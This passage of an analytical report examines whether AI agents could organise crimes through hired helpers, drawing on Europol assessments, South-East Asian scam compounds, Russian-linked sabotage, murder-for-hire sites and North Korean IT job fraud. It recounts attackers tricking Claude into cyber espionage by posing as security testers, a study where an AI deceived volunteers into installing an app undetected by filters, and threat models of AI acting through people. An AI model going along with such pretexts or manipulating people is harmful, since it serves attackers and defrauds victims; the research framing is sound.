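It also assumes that the organiser can keep trying after repeated failures. If each of five steps works half the time, the organiser needs 32 attempts on average for one success. With one helper for each step, paid an invented price of $1,000 in advance, that comes to $160,000. New helpers would also have to keep coming forward, and banks, website operators and the police would have to learn almost nothing from the earlier failures.

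Finally, although exposure does little harm to an AI, a person in Texas who tells an AI agent to organise a crime can still go to prison for it. The reply therefore applies better to an AI acting on its own, or to an organiser whom the police can't reach. North Korea's government is an organiser of the second kind, because American police can arrest a facilitator in Texas but not the officials in Pyongyang who run the scheme.

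## The case that the danger is criminals and states using AI

North Korea's government is out of reach of American police, and it has money and staff who follow orders, which an AI agent would have to find for itself. Large criminal groups also have money and staff. Many police agencies, and the teams at AI companies that look for misuse, therefore worry most about existing organisations that adopt AI. These organisations already intend to commit crimes but are short of people who can program, write persuasively and speak their victims' languages, and AI can do some of that work.

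### Europol on AI and organised crime

Europol, the European Union's law enforcement agency, sees AI mainly as a way for criminals to do more of what they already do. Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), which draws on thousands of police investigations, reports that generative AI has made digital crime possible for people without technical skills, because it can write messages in many languages, produce malicious software and imitate voices. Automation also lets established groups reach more victims with fewer resources.

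Europol's boldest prediction in the assessment is that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks". Europol presents this only as a possibility and gives no example, so it is weak evidence that AI will organise crimes by itself.

A year later, Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) was less consistent. Its chapter on fraud calls AI agents "a developing driver for crime", but its closing pages claim that criminals have "already begun" using agents to run entire operations with little or no human involvement. Both could be true if only a few groups have started, but the closing passage cites no case. The uses Europol describes more concretely are modest. Criminals use AI to help write code and call-centre scripts, and they use voice bots to question large numbers of potential victims before human operators take over. Europol expects an "autonomous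 digital workforce" to replace labour-intensive fraud.

Fraud still employs a lot of people. Europol's *Decoding the EU’s most threatening criminal networks* (2026) counts 731 of these networks with more than 400,000 members, or about 550 each on average. One case, an investment fraud run from call centres in Albania, had around 450 employees and cost its victims at least €50 million before police dismantled it in 2026. Europol also found recruitment hubs for call-centre workers fluent in European languages. Fraudsters would hardly need these hubs if AI had already ended the shortage of language skills, although phone calls are harder to automate than text messages.

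In June 2026 Europol's acting director, Jürgen Ebner, told a press conference that "all crime" is "accelerated by AI and technology" (Euronews, 2026). That claim is surely too broad, and Europol has some interest in stressing the threat because it wants police to have more AI tools and better access to data. Its descriptions of particular cases are more useful than general claims like this one.

### The scam compounds

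The most detailed evidence of how a criminal organisation uses AI comes from South-East Asia, where crime syndicates run online scams from guarded compounds. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) cites an estimate by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) that scams cost victims between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. UNODC (2024) estimated 2023 losses at $18 billion to $37 billion. The newer figure also covers Australia and New Zealand, so comparing the two would exaggerate the growth.

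The UN's evidence on AI's role is thinner. In 2024 UNODC called generative AI a "powerful force multiplier" and reported that mentions of deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio) had risen by more than 600% on the online platforms it monitored. JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech* (2024) reported this as a 600% rise in deepfake content itself. Neither figure measures crime, and people may mention a new tool long before they use it. Koroleva reports that by July 2026 UNODC had documented criminals using generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud, but this doesn't show how much of the money they would have stolen without AI.

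*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines how the compounds work, drawing on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived trafficking, and 30 were more senior, including team leaders and money launderers. The study concerns romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends a stranger online, builds trust over weeks or months, and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

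The work has three stages: finding victims, winning their trust and taking their money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages, which consist mostly of sending text messages from a script. Once a victim trusted them, these workers had to hand the conversation to someone senior. The other 40 or so staff took the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else.

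Syndicates trick or force many low-level workers into the job. Managers set quotas and threaten people who miss them, and inflated charges for everyday things keep workers in debt. One insider had to pay for "breathing seaside air". Standardised training lets people with no experience start quickly.

The compounds avoid the problem Reuter described, in which criminal employees cheat, inform on their employers or work badly when out of sight. Managers don't need to trust the workers because they can watch, confine and hurt them. An AI agent that hires strangers by message can't do any of this. The compounds are therefore strong evidence of what an established syndicate can do, but weak evidence that an AI could do the same from a distance.

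### Whether AI replaces the workers

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI. All 34 people they asked reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies based on the earlier conversation. Most also described face-swapping software for short video calls. Fewer than 35% described trials of fuller automation, such as one worker using AI to keep up several conversations at once.

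None of the insiders reported an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage, let alone the whole scam. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. They also thought the final stage was too important to hand over to AI, since one mistake could waste weeks of work.

AI mostly supplemented the trafficked workforce rather than replacing it, and UNODC's 2026 findings suggest that the syndicates still want human workers. Koroleva lists nine European languages, including Polish and Norwegian, whose speakers the industry has sought in job advertisements.

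Hughes and colleagues searched open forums, whereas the compounds are closed organisations with their own software teams and, in some cases, AI specialists. Yet the two studies' findings about the role of AI are largely the same. People use it to produce text and run the fraud themselves.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could take over the trust-building. For a week, 22 volunteers each exchanged text messages with two partners. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also trusted the AI more, and several praised it as a good listener.

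The gap is large, but the experiment was small and the comparison was not quite fair. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice and a violent boss. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. Nobody risked any savings. The experiment does show that an AI could pass as a friendly stranger for a week, even with models that are now well out of date. The three content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested flagged none of the conversations, probably because a scammer who is still building trust sounds like anyone making a friend.

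Gressel and colleagues expect syndicates to automate the first two stages as AI gets cheaper and police raid more compounds. This seems likely, because syndicates have to house and guard forced workers, and some escape and describe the operation to researchers, as many of the study's interviewees did. Automation would spare some people from forced labour but make the fraud harder to investigate.

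AI wouldn't necessarily multiply income immediately, though. Suppose it doubled the number of victims who reached the final stage in the Myanmar division. The division's income would double only if the senior staff who take the money could deal with twice as many people.

### A state that used an AI agent

States can use AI in the same way, and one case was much more automated than the compounds. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. The Hacker News (2025) lists the targets as large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose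 the targets. Claude did most of the work, 80 to 90% of it according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

That percentage can mislead because it doesn't measure how much each task matters. Choosing a target may take an hour and breaking in may take days, but the choice determines who gets hurt. The account also comes from Anthropic, whose product, Claude, the attackers misused. Anthropic could see what they did with Claude, but outsiders can't check this, and the company had an interest in showing that it had caught them.

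The attackers deceived Claude into believing it was helping to test computer defences. This reverses Krook's examples, because people hid the crime from the AI. The campaign is good evidence that a state can get skilled work out of an AI agent, but it involved no hired strangers and no AI with a harmful goal of its own.

Because the group relied on Anthropic's AI model, the company could notice the attack and ban the accounts. An attacker running a capable model on its own computers would avoid this.

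States also get criminals to act for them. Europol says criminal networks carry out cyberattacks, and possibly sabotage, for hostile governments. The governments can then deny involvement, and the criminals get money or protection. Europol describes such governments as "simply another customer" for people who sell criminal services. A government that buys this help faces some of the trust problems that sceptics describe, but it can pay well, and it can offer refuge from foreign police, which an AI agent can't.

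### How this view differs from the other two

People who hold this view don't need to assume that any AI is misaligned, because an AI that did exactly what its user asked would still be dangerous if the user were a scam syndicate. In Bengio's formula, they are concerned with the chance that someone deliberately gives an AI a harmful goal, although most of the crimes they have in mind are far from catastrophic.

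People who hold this view can also accept nearly everything sceptics say about hired strangers. A syndicate with its own compound, or a state with its own hackers, may rarely need to hire strangers. These organisations already meet several of the five conditions for a successful scheme, and AI mainly helps them with the fourth, competent work.

The views also differ over how harm would grow. Karnofsky and the other writers who fear an AI that acts through people mostly worry about a single disaster. On the police view, harm grows with the number of organised criminals who adopt AI and with how much it helps each of them. In an invented example, 1,000 groups each steal $10 million a year, or $10 billion in total. If 20% of them adopt AI and each of these steals 50% more, the total rises to $11 billion. If all of them adopt it, the total reaches $15 billion, though no single group steals more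 than $15 million.

This view is easier to test than the fear of a takeover, because the extra harm should appear in records of fraud and other crimes. But it is hard to tell how much of that harm AI caused. Scam losses can also rise because syndicates traffic more workers or because more people own cryptocurrency, and the UN and Europol figures don't separate these causes. There is strong evidence that organised criminals use AI, but the evidence of how much extra harm they do with it is still weak. The same problem arises with North Korea's IT workers, who also use AI.

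Police can break up criminal networks, but others take their place. Of the 821 networks that Europol considered most threatening in 2024, 76% were no longer on its list two years later, partly because of police action. But the new list had 533 networks that weren't on the old one. If newcomers adopt AI from the start, its use could spread even while police break up older networks.

AI may also weaken the assumption that large organisations are the main danger. If it can do most of the work of a 300-person scam division, a few people might run one without a compound. But they wouldn't have a syndicate's staff or a state's protection, and they might have to hire strangers for anything the AI couldn't do, with all the risks that sceptics describe.

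## Whether strangers hired online carry out serious crimes

Some people do commit serious crimes for strangers they know only through messages. In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, a young Ukrainian builder in London, burned a car and started fires at a block of flats and a house, all within five days. All three targets were linked to Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the time. The judge said in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026) that Lavrynovych had never met the man who hired him, whom he had saved in his phone as "EL Money". Lavrynovych didn't ask whose car he was burning or why.

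Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, although a child was asleep above the entrance of the house. Police arrested Lavrynovych within hours of the last fire. The court jailed him for seven years and his middleman for two, according to *You attacked the home of a very high ranking individual*, an analysis by KCSI, an intelligence research centre at King's College London. The Nightly (2026) reported from the trial that Lavrynovych was never paid for the fires. The Metropolitan Police's *Two men sentenced for conspiracy to commit arson* (2026) warned anyone tempted by such an offer that they wouldn't get the promised pay either.

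The court never established who EL was. The BBC (2026) traced the fires to the Russian state, but the head of counter-terrorism policing in London said there was no evidence that Russia was behind them (Holden, 2026).

Bengio suggested that criminals would carry out tasks without knowing that an AI was paying them. This case makes that easier to believe, because Lavrynovych knew so little about EL that he could hardly have told whether EL was a person. But he knew he was starting fires, so EL didn't need to disguise the job as a harmless errand, the way Krook's imaginary organisers do.

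### Sabotage attributed to Russia

Western officials have blamed Russia for many similar attacks since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, counts 151 incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026 and describes 172 perpetrators. The Associated Press (2025) separately counted 145 by December 2025, including only incidents that Western officials linked to Russia, its proxies or its ally Belarus. Vladimir Putin's spokesman denied any connection. Both counts rely heavily on governments that support Ukraine, though courts in Poland, Lithuania and Britain have convicted people in some of the cases.

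About 95% of the 172 perpetrators in ICCT's data had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Almost all of them wanted money, including most of the 26 who clearly supported the Russian government. Eleven were under 18, and another 14 were between 18 and 21. DW reported an average age of 30 from an earlier version of the data. The largest group came from former Soviet states and lived elsewhere in Europe. Many of these were Ukrainian refugees in their thirties to fifties who were in debt, out of work or in manual jobs. Forty-four perpetrators had criminal records. About half travelled to the country for the attack and left straight afterwards.

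Not all of these people were strangers hired online. Some had known their contact since before the war, others joined through friends or people they met in prison, and a few supporters of Russia volunteered. Roughly 90% acted with at least one other person, although such recruits are commonly pictured as acting alone. ICCT doesn't say how many had dealt only with a stranger online, so we can't use its data to measure exactly how well such strangers perform.

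The pay was low for the risk. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on a workshop of police, researchers and journalists and reports offers from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for murder. A Canadian teenager got about $600 for reconnaissance in Poland, and most of the travellers in ICCT's data got a few hundred euros. Such small sums suggest that many recruits badly misjudged the risk or were too short of money to care.

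Some recruits didn't even get what they had been promised. The 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in 2024 expected €10,000 and received a used car. Here the organiser cheated the helper, the reverse of what sceptics usually worry about. A seller who did this on a drug market would soon have bad ratings. These recruits had no ratings to consult, and the attacks continued.

In the earlier version of the data, which ran to July 2025, the perpetrators carried out 89 of 110 incidents (81%), and the authorities foiled the other 21. This rate is weak evidence of skill, because the incidents range from bombs to graffiti and some were easy to carry out. In one case, a group of Serbians left pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris. Attacks that go ahead can also achieve very little. The Associated Press found that most known acts of sabotage did minimal damage.

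Some of the attackers were clumsy. In January 2025 a Moldovan man on his first visit to Estonia set fire to a Ukrainian restaurant there, and a video shows him running away with his arm burning. Police caught him and his accomplice in Italy. In September 2024 two pairs of foreigners attacked a company in Lithuania that made military equipment for Ukraine, and the second pair couldn't get the equipment to burn. The network also sent a Cuban to assess the damage, perhaps because the organisers didn't trust the attackers' reports. Reuter's point about supervising criminals from a distance evidently applies to intelligence services too.

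A few attacks were much more serious. In the summer of 2024 parcels sent from Lithuania exploded or caught fire at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham, so cargo companies tightened their security. In November 2025 explosives went off under a freight train in eastern Poland, and damage elsewhere on the line stopped a train carrying almost 500 people. Nobody was hurt in the railway attack.

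However, the people behind the most serious plots were usually experienced. The man officials accuse of coordinating a plot to put explosives on cargo planes had been involved in smuggling guns and explosives. One of the railway attackers reportedly had a long relationship with Russian intelligence and had taken part in a failed attack on a factory in Ukraine. Supporters of Russia also tended to take on more ambitious jobs than other recruits, often for several thousand euros. One such group burned down a London warehouse that held military equipment for Ukraine. An organiser who could offer only money would find it harder to attract people like them.

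Poland's internal security service says that in 2023 Russia relied mainly on one-time recruits found online, but in 2024 and 2025 it put more effort into cells drawn from organised crime and preferred people with military or police experience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026) adds that Polish authorities have arrested 62 people in their espionage investigations. The change suggests that cheap strangers couldn't do everything Russia wanted, but Russia may also have moved on to harder targets, such as railways rather than restaurants.

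Russia can tolerate a lot of bad work, because even failed attacks frighten people and keep the police busy. The head of one large European intelligence service told the Associated Press that Russian interference now takes up as much of the agency's time as terrorism. An organiser who needed one particular thing done would gain much less from a failed attack. Most of these attacks also required only a few people to do something simple, so they didn't depend on a long plan in which every step had to work.

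### Violence for hire

European gangs also order violence from a distance. Europol calls this "violence-as-a-service", and in April 2025 it launched a task force against it, GRIMM, which includes police forces from 11 countries. The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* (2026) reports that in the first year they arrested 280 suspects, plus six people Europol calls high-value targets, and identified more than 1,417 people connected with the trade. The crimes ranged from assaults to murders, and many of the people hired were youngsters, according to the Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026).

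These gangs seem to use minors more than the Russian campaign, in which only about 6% of known perpetrators were under 18. Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM* says the gangs often rely on young, inexperienced people. Recruiters offer them money, status or a sense of belonging, while the organisers stay out of sight and leave the recruits to face the police. The law journal eucrim's *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* notes that the task force wants technology companies to help detect the recruitment of minors.

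One might picture a boss abroad sending a message to a teenager, but there are usually several people between them. TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* breaks down the 193 arrests of the first six months:

- 84 recruiters
- 63 people suspected of carrying out or planning the violence
- 40 people who provided other help
- 6 instigators, who ordered it

Recruiters and other helpers made up 64% of those arrested, so many people work in the trade without attacking anyone. The figures don't show how many people a typical attack needs, because police may have concentrated on recruiters.

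In August and September 2026, police arrested five more suspected organisers and recruiters in Spain, Morocco and France. One of them, a 21-year-old Swede, is suspected of about 20 serious violent offences, including murders and attempted murders. Albanian Daily News' *Ordering Violence from Abroad* (2026) reports that he allegedly trained young recruits to kill and supplied their guns and explosives. If he did, the recruits had much more support than a message and a promise of payment.

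These cases are strong evidence that some people will kill for a remote organiser. They are weaker evidence that an AI agent could arrange a killing, because a gang has members who can deliver a weapon, teach a recruit to use it and presumably punish a recruit who takes the money and does nothing. Europol reports arrests but not how many attacks gangs order, so we don't know how often recruits carry them out.

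### Murder-for-hire websites

Websites that offer to arrange a murder for any paying customer have a much worse record. The best-known one, which operated under several names, was a fraud. Customers named a victim, said how and when they wanted the person killed, and typically paid $5,000 to $20,000. Vice's *The Alleged Scammers Behind the Most Notorious Murder-for-Hire Site Have Been Arrested* reports that the site received thousands of orders over the years.

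Cybersecurity Ventures' *How a British Journalist Exposed a Hitman-for-Hire Website*, citing The Times, reports that customers paid the site more than £400,000 to have about 175 people killed. That is about £2,300 per intended victim, well below the usual price, so some customers may have paid only part of it.

The customers lost their money, and some went to prison. In 2016 a Nevada woman paid about $5,000 to have her ex-husband killed. The U.S. Department of Justice says she got no refund, and a court sentenced her to five years in prison. OCCRP's *Italian Police Arrest Man who Hired Hitman on the Dark Web* reports that an Illinois woman who paid $12,000 to a similar site pleaded guilty to attempted murder. A New Jersey man lost $20,000. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), he was the latest of several people charged with soliciting murder after hackers gave the authorities information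 about a site's users. Customers had to identify the person they wanted killed, so the site's records were strong evidence against them.

In January 2026 police in Romania, working with British police, arrested two men suspected of running such a site and seized at least $600,000 in cryptocurrency. ROCU, the network of regional organised crime units in England and Wales, says none of the site's services were genuine.

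The sellers had little reason to carry out the murders. They earned the same money by doing nothing, without risking a murder charge, and reputation does little to keep a seller honest over a single large job. The intended victims were still in danger, because a customer who wanted them dead might try another way.

The people behind the best-known site did get others to burn cars. SOFREP, reposting an investigation by the technology magazine Motherboard, describes this as part of the fraud. It is another case of an anonymous organiser getting people to commit arson. The site's operators seem never to have tried to arrange a killing, so we can't conclude that they would have failed.

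### How the three compare

| | Sabotage attributed to Russia | Gang violence | Murder-for-hire websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people do the job? | Often: 81% of incidents in the earlier data | Sometimes, including murders; rate unknown | No |
| Quality of the work | Mostly limited damage, with a few serious attacks | Mixed; many recruits inexperienced | Nothing to judge |
| Known arrests | 62 in Polish espionage cases alone | 280 in the task force's first year | Several customers and some suspected operators |
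| Share of offenders arrested | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did investigators identify the organiser? | Sometimes, but usually out of reach | Sometimes, often after several crimes | Customers, yes, when records leaked |

The seriousness of murder compared with arson only partly explains the difference, since gangs do get murders done. What the customer buys also matters. Customers of the websites bought a finished crime from a seller who had no reason to deliver it. Russia's handlers and the gangs recruited workers themselves, or through people they already knew, and kept giving out jobs. An AI agent that placed an order with a murder website would lose its money. If it recruited people directly, its position would be more like EL's, and its chances would depend on how hard the job was.

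In the more successful cases, the organiser usually had help from other people. Lavrynovych had a middleman. Officials told the Associated Press that Russian intelligence officers often work through recruiters with criminal connections. *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, links one dance teacher in Russia to at least a dozen saboteurs in four EU countries in 2024. Ukrainian media have a reason to publicise such cases because Ukraine is at war with Russia, but ICCT independently describes recruiters who drew on people they knew. North Korea's job fraud also relies on hired people abroad, though mostly for much less risky work.

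Organisers are harder to catch than the people they hire, but being far away doesn't always protect them. Only 6 of the 193 people (about 3%) arrested in the gang task force's first six months were instigators. Police later found several suspected leaders abroad, one of them after about 20 alleged offences. Ukraine's security service has named a Russian military intelligence officer as the superior of the man officials blame for the Polish railway attack, but the officer remains out of reach of Polish courts.

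### What the records miss

All these figures come from cases that somebody noticed. Failed crimes are often easier to solve, for example when a camera records an attacker setting his own arm on fire, so the figures may overstate the failure rate.

Studying only solved cases can make hired strangers seem less successful than they are. Suppose strangers take on 100 jobs and succeed at half of them. If police solve 60% of the failures and 20% of the successes, they will have solved 30 failures and 10 successes. The success rate among the solved cases would be 25%, when the real rate is 50%.

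Russia's recruits may have committed many acts of sabotage in Germany competently enough to get away. The German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, whereas ICCT attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Police rarely identify the culprits. However, some of the 320 attempts probably had nothing to do with Russia.

Attribution also takes time. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its latest update, 29 happened before the summer of 2025. The Associated Press counted 26 arson and explosives plots in 2024 and only six in 2025, but that drop may shrink as investigations finish. Intelligence officials also told its reporters that Russia had scaled back the campaign in late 2024 and early 2025, probably to please the new American administration, before resuming it.

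Other omissions make hired strangers look more reliable than they are. If a recruit ignores an offer, loses his nerve or takes some money and vanishes, researchers have no incident to count. Intelligence services also keep some foiled plots secret. Because the 81% figure is the share of known incidents that went ahead, the share of all recruits who did their jobs could be far lower. We can't tell which bias is larger, so nobody can give a trustworthy success rate for strangers hired online.

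Hackers exposed the records of one murder website, so investigators could see its orders whether or not an arrest had followed. This makes the evidence against that site unusually good, but it is weaker evidence about killers who never advertise to the public and work only for customers they know.

### Whether AI did the recruiting

As far as the published accounts show, people did the recruiting in these cases. ICCT's update describes Russian handlers, friends and old acquaintances who persuaded others to take part, and it doesn't mention AI. Some recruiters may have used a chatbot to translate or polish their messages, as workers in the scam compounds do, but recruits would have found this hard to detect.

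AI could probably make this kind of recruitment cheaper, since one handler could hold more conversations in more languages. That would help most with small attacks that need little skill, where an organiser can tolerate many failures. It would probably help less with harder attacks, for which Russia seems to prefer experienced people.

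## How North Korean job fraud works and how large it has grown

North Korea's IT worker scheme is probably the best-documented case of an organiser acting through strangers on a large scale. Its helpers have less to do than the people who started fires for strangers, most of whom knew they were committing a crime. The helpers keep a computer switched on at home, sit through an interview under another name or write code, and some do not know who is paying them.

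### From application to wages

Several governments described the usual pattern in a joint warning, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (Japan's Ministry of Finance, 2026). A worker forges identity papers or uses a real person's, and opens accounts on websites where companies look for staff or freelancers. If a company hires him, he does the work from abroad while a facilitator makes him appear to be in the right country. His pay often goes into the bank account of someone else, who takes a fee and passes on the rest.

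A company may think it has hired one programmer when a team shares the job, with different members answering its messages at different times of day. The MSMT found teams in at least eight countries between January 2024 and September 2025: China, Russia, Laos, Cambodia and four African countries. China had by far the most workers, with 1,000 to 1,500.

Workers also take data, sometimes only to show their managers in the scheme that they are working. According to the FBI, most of them must record their screens so that someone can track their daily work. These recordings can take confidential material out of the company. They also partly solve the problem of supervision that Reuter described, at least for work done on a computer.

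Some workers also extort the companies that hired them. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean IT Workers Holding Data Hostage for Extortion, FBI Warns* reports an earlier warning that workers had copied their former employers' code and threatened to release it unless the companies paid. When some refused, the workers published the code.

Even so, the main aim is to earn money, and theft and extortion are sidelines for some teams, according to *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, a report by the security company Flare and researchers at IBM. 38 North thinks the MSMT blurs the line between earning wages and hacking. In 2024, people who were probably IT workers stole cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million from an online game, but they struggled to move it and showed little skill at hiding its origin. They knew how to write the kind of software they stole from but weren't trained in theft.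 A worker who gets inside a company may therefore not be able to carry out a more ambitious crime there.

### The FBI's October 2026 alert

On 13 October 2026 the FBI warned that North Korea was using thousands of these workers against Western companies, and that dozens of teams were hiring Americans and others for a wider range of tasks. Companies had got better at spotting the workers, and the police had disrupted some of their operations. The workers responded by paying more intermediaries to deal with employers.

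An FBI alert from the previous year (FBI, 2025) listed fewer tasks for American facilitators, who received company laptops and connected them to the internet, sent some of the laptops abroad, and opened bank accounts and accounts on job websites. The 2026 alert adds tasks that put the facilitator in front of the employer. Some Americans now appear on camera, attend interviews or meetings, confirm false identities, and take drug tests or give fingerprints in the worker's place. The FBI describes the range of tasks as expanding, though it may have known about some of them earlier without listing them. Some of these tasks, such as giving a urine sample, are impossible for a remote organiser, whether it is a programmer in Pyongyang or an AI agent.

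The workers look for Americans who are short of money. Some have discussed where to find them online, and have sought out people who would probably do what they were asked without question for enough money. The workers also invent elaborate stories, companies and official documents to make their requests believable. The FBI doesn't estimate how many of the Americans who help them know what they are part of.

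The freelancers who take over whole jobs usually live in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, and work for a fraction of the salary. In an invented example, if the job pays $120,000 a year and the freelancer accepts $30,000, the North Korean keeps $90,000 before other costs and has time to look for another job. North Korean teams also pay freelancers to take interviews, or to apply for as many jobs as they can in a given period. The employer may then deal only with people who have never been to North Korea, and the freelancer may think he is helping an ordinary contractor with too much work.

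The FBI also reports that workers have threatened physical violence to demand payments and to try to make Americans continue when they wanted to stop. Its alert mentions no actual attack, and someone in China or North Korea would probably find it hard to arrange one, but the person threatened can't be sure of that. An AI agent could send the same threats, although sceptics are right that it would struggle to punish a helper who cheats it.

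Teams now also run more laptop farms, with fewer machines in each, so that they lose less when one fails. A hypothetical team with 100 laptops split evenly between two houses would lose 50 in one raid. With 20 houses it would lose only five, but 20 households could talk to the police.

The state takes an estimated 85–90% of the revenue. 38 North, citing the MSMT, puts a typical worker's earnings at $3,500 to $10,000 a month. If the state takes the same share from each worker, he keeps about $350 to $1,500. An American who lends his name for half of the salary may earn several times as much as the person who does the job. North Korea can pay its own workers very little because they can't easily leave, but it has to pay outsiders like the American a market rate.

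The FBI doesn't think any single warning sign can reliably identify these workers, because much of what they do looks like normal remote work. Strict filters would reject many honest applicants. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026) advises employers that they must also respect discrimination and privacy laws while they investigate. But *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (Fisch, Junck and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company that hires one of these workers by mistake may suffer a costly data breach and could even face criminal liability.

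### Inside one team

The most precise figures come from a team that tried to place a worker at Nisos, an American firm that investigates this kind of fraud. In June 2025 a man who said he lived in Florida applied for a job there. His interviewers suspected that he was reading out answers, so they asked how he had been affected by a recent hurricane, which Nisos had made up. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he calmly described some light wind and rain.

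Nisos, working with law enforcement, pretended to hire an applicant and sent him a laptop that it could monitor. The laptop went to a house in Florida, where its camera showed a closet full of other companies' machines. About 40 devices were on the house's network, and about 20 of them were in active use. The man logged into his own accounts on the laptop, which led the investigators to his team's internal messages. Rubrik's *The Cell* (2026), a companion to a podcast about the investigation, explains that the team used these messages to record every application, interview, rejection and offer, and ranked its members by output. Members also shared their failures so that the others could learn from them.

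Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* describes an organisation much like a sales department. An administrator and a manager were at the top, team leaders were below them, and about 22 workers at the bottom each ran one to four false identities. Nisos has moderate confidence that some of the workers were in North Korea, and thinks others worked from elsewhere. NBC News reported evidence that they were in China.

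Nisos (2026) published the team's results for December 2024 to September 2025, and Rubrik gives those of the most active member.

| | Whole team | Average per worker | Most active worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 166,893 | 7,586 | 26,688 |
| Interviews | 21,645 | 984 | 5,781 |
| Job offers | 76 | 3.5 | Unknown |

About 13% of the team's applications led to an interview, and the team needed roughly 285 interviews for each offer. That makes about one offer for every 2,200 applications, or 0.05%. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* gives the rate from application to offer as 0.35%, but that is the share of interviews that led to offers.

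Rubrik says that Nisos watched the team send 160,000 job applications between June and September, but Nisos reports a similar total over roughly nine months. The longer period is much more plausible. Nisos gained access in the summer of 2025 and could read older records, so Rubrik probably confused the months when Nisos was watching with the months the records covered.

The interview figures are odd, even over nine months. The most active worker's 5,781 interviews average about 21 a day, with no days off. At half an hour each, they would take more than ten hours a day, on top of nearly 100 applications and any paid work. Nisos doesn't say in its public summary what counted as an interview, so the total may include brief screening calls, automated tests, or interviews that helpers attended for him. He may also have exaggerated the number, since his managers ranked him on it. The number of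 offers is more trustworthy because an offer is easier to define and harder to fake.

But offers don't always lead to jobs. NBC News reports that five American companies employed workers from the network during the roughly three-month investigation. The team's messages included announcements that a member had got his "dream job" and, days later, that he had lost it.

A rough calculation suggests that the jobs may have lasted only one to three months. The advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $230,000 a year. If all 76 offers led to jobs paying $100,000 a year and each job lasted three months, the team would have earned $1.9 million, or about $9,600 a month for each worker. If each job lasted one month, each worker would have earned about $3,200 a month. These figures are close to the top and bottom of the MSMT's range for a typical worker's earnings, so the team was probably fairly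 ordinary, despite its enormous number of applications.

Once a member had a job, the team could handle the work in three ways. An American could act as the employee while a North Korean did the work, and the two usually split the salary equally. The North Korean could do both himself, or he could act as the employee and pass the work to a freelancer. The team also paid for small services, such as $300 to an American who took a drug test, and bought stolen identity details and accounts from criminal sellers for $20 to $200 an item. Criminal markets work best for small, repeated purchases like these, and a bad one cost the team very little.

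The arrangements sometimes broke down. Rubrik describes a chief executive whose remote employee vanished. A developer in India then demanded $10,000 in back pay from the company because he had built an entire app for the missing man. The organiser had cheated the helper, as with the teenager who burned the shop in Vilnius. This time the helper complained to the victim, which is a risk for any organiser that doesn't pay its helpers.

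All of this evidence comes from one team, which was careless enough to apply to a company that hunts for such teams. More cautious teams may send fewer applications and keep their jobs longer.

### Other teams and other kinds of work

*PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, published by the security company Recorded Future in August 2026, covers several groups of workers who were probably in China. One group applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025. Together, the groups used at least 22 false identities, and Recorded Future thinks it highly likely that they held jobs at ten or more organisations.

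These figures are not directly comparable with those from Nisos, although the number 22 appears in both. Nisos counted 22 people, each with up to four identities, while Recorded Future counted 22 identities, some of which shared an operator. Recorded Future also counted the companies that received applications, not the applications themselves, as Nisos did. A team can apply to one company many times, and these workers sometimes applied for the same job under several names. Both investigations found people sending applications in bulk, up to 60 or more a day in Recorded Future's case, and working for several employers at once.

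Recorded Future also saw how the workers performed in their jobs. In one recorded meeting, a manager praised a worker's programming but criticised him for missing meetings at short notice and communicating poorly. The workers seemed to care more about finding their next jobs than about attending meetings for their current ones. A colleague helping one of them with his tasks wrote that he would be away for his birthday and suggested finding an easy assignment in the meantime. The scheme only needs to keep some employers paying for a while, and the workers did their jobs well enough for that.

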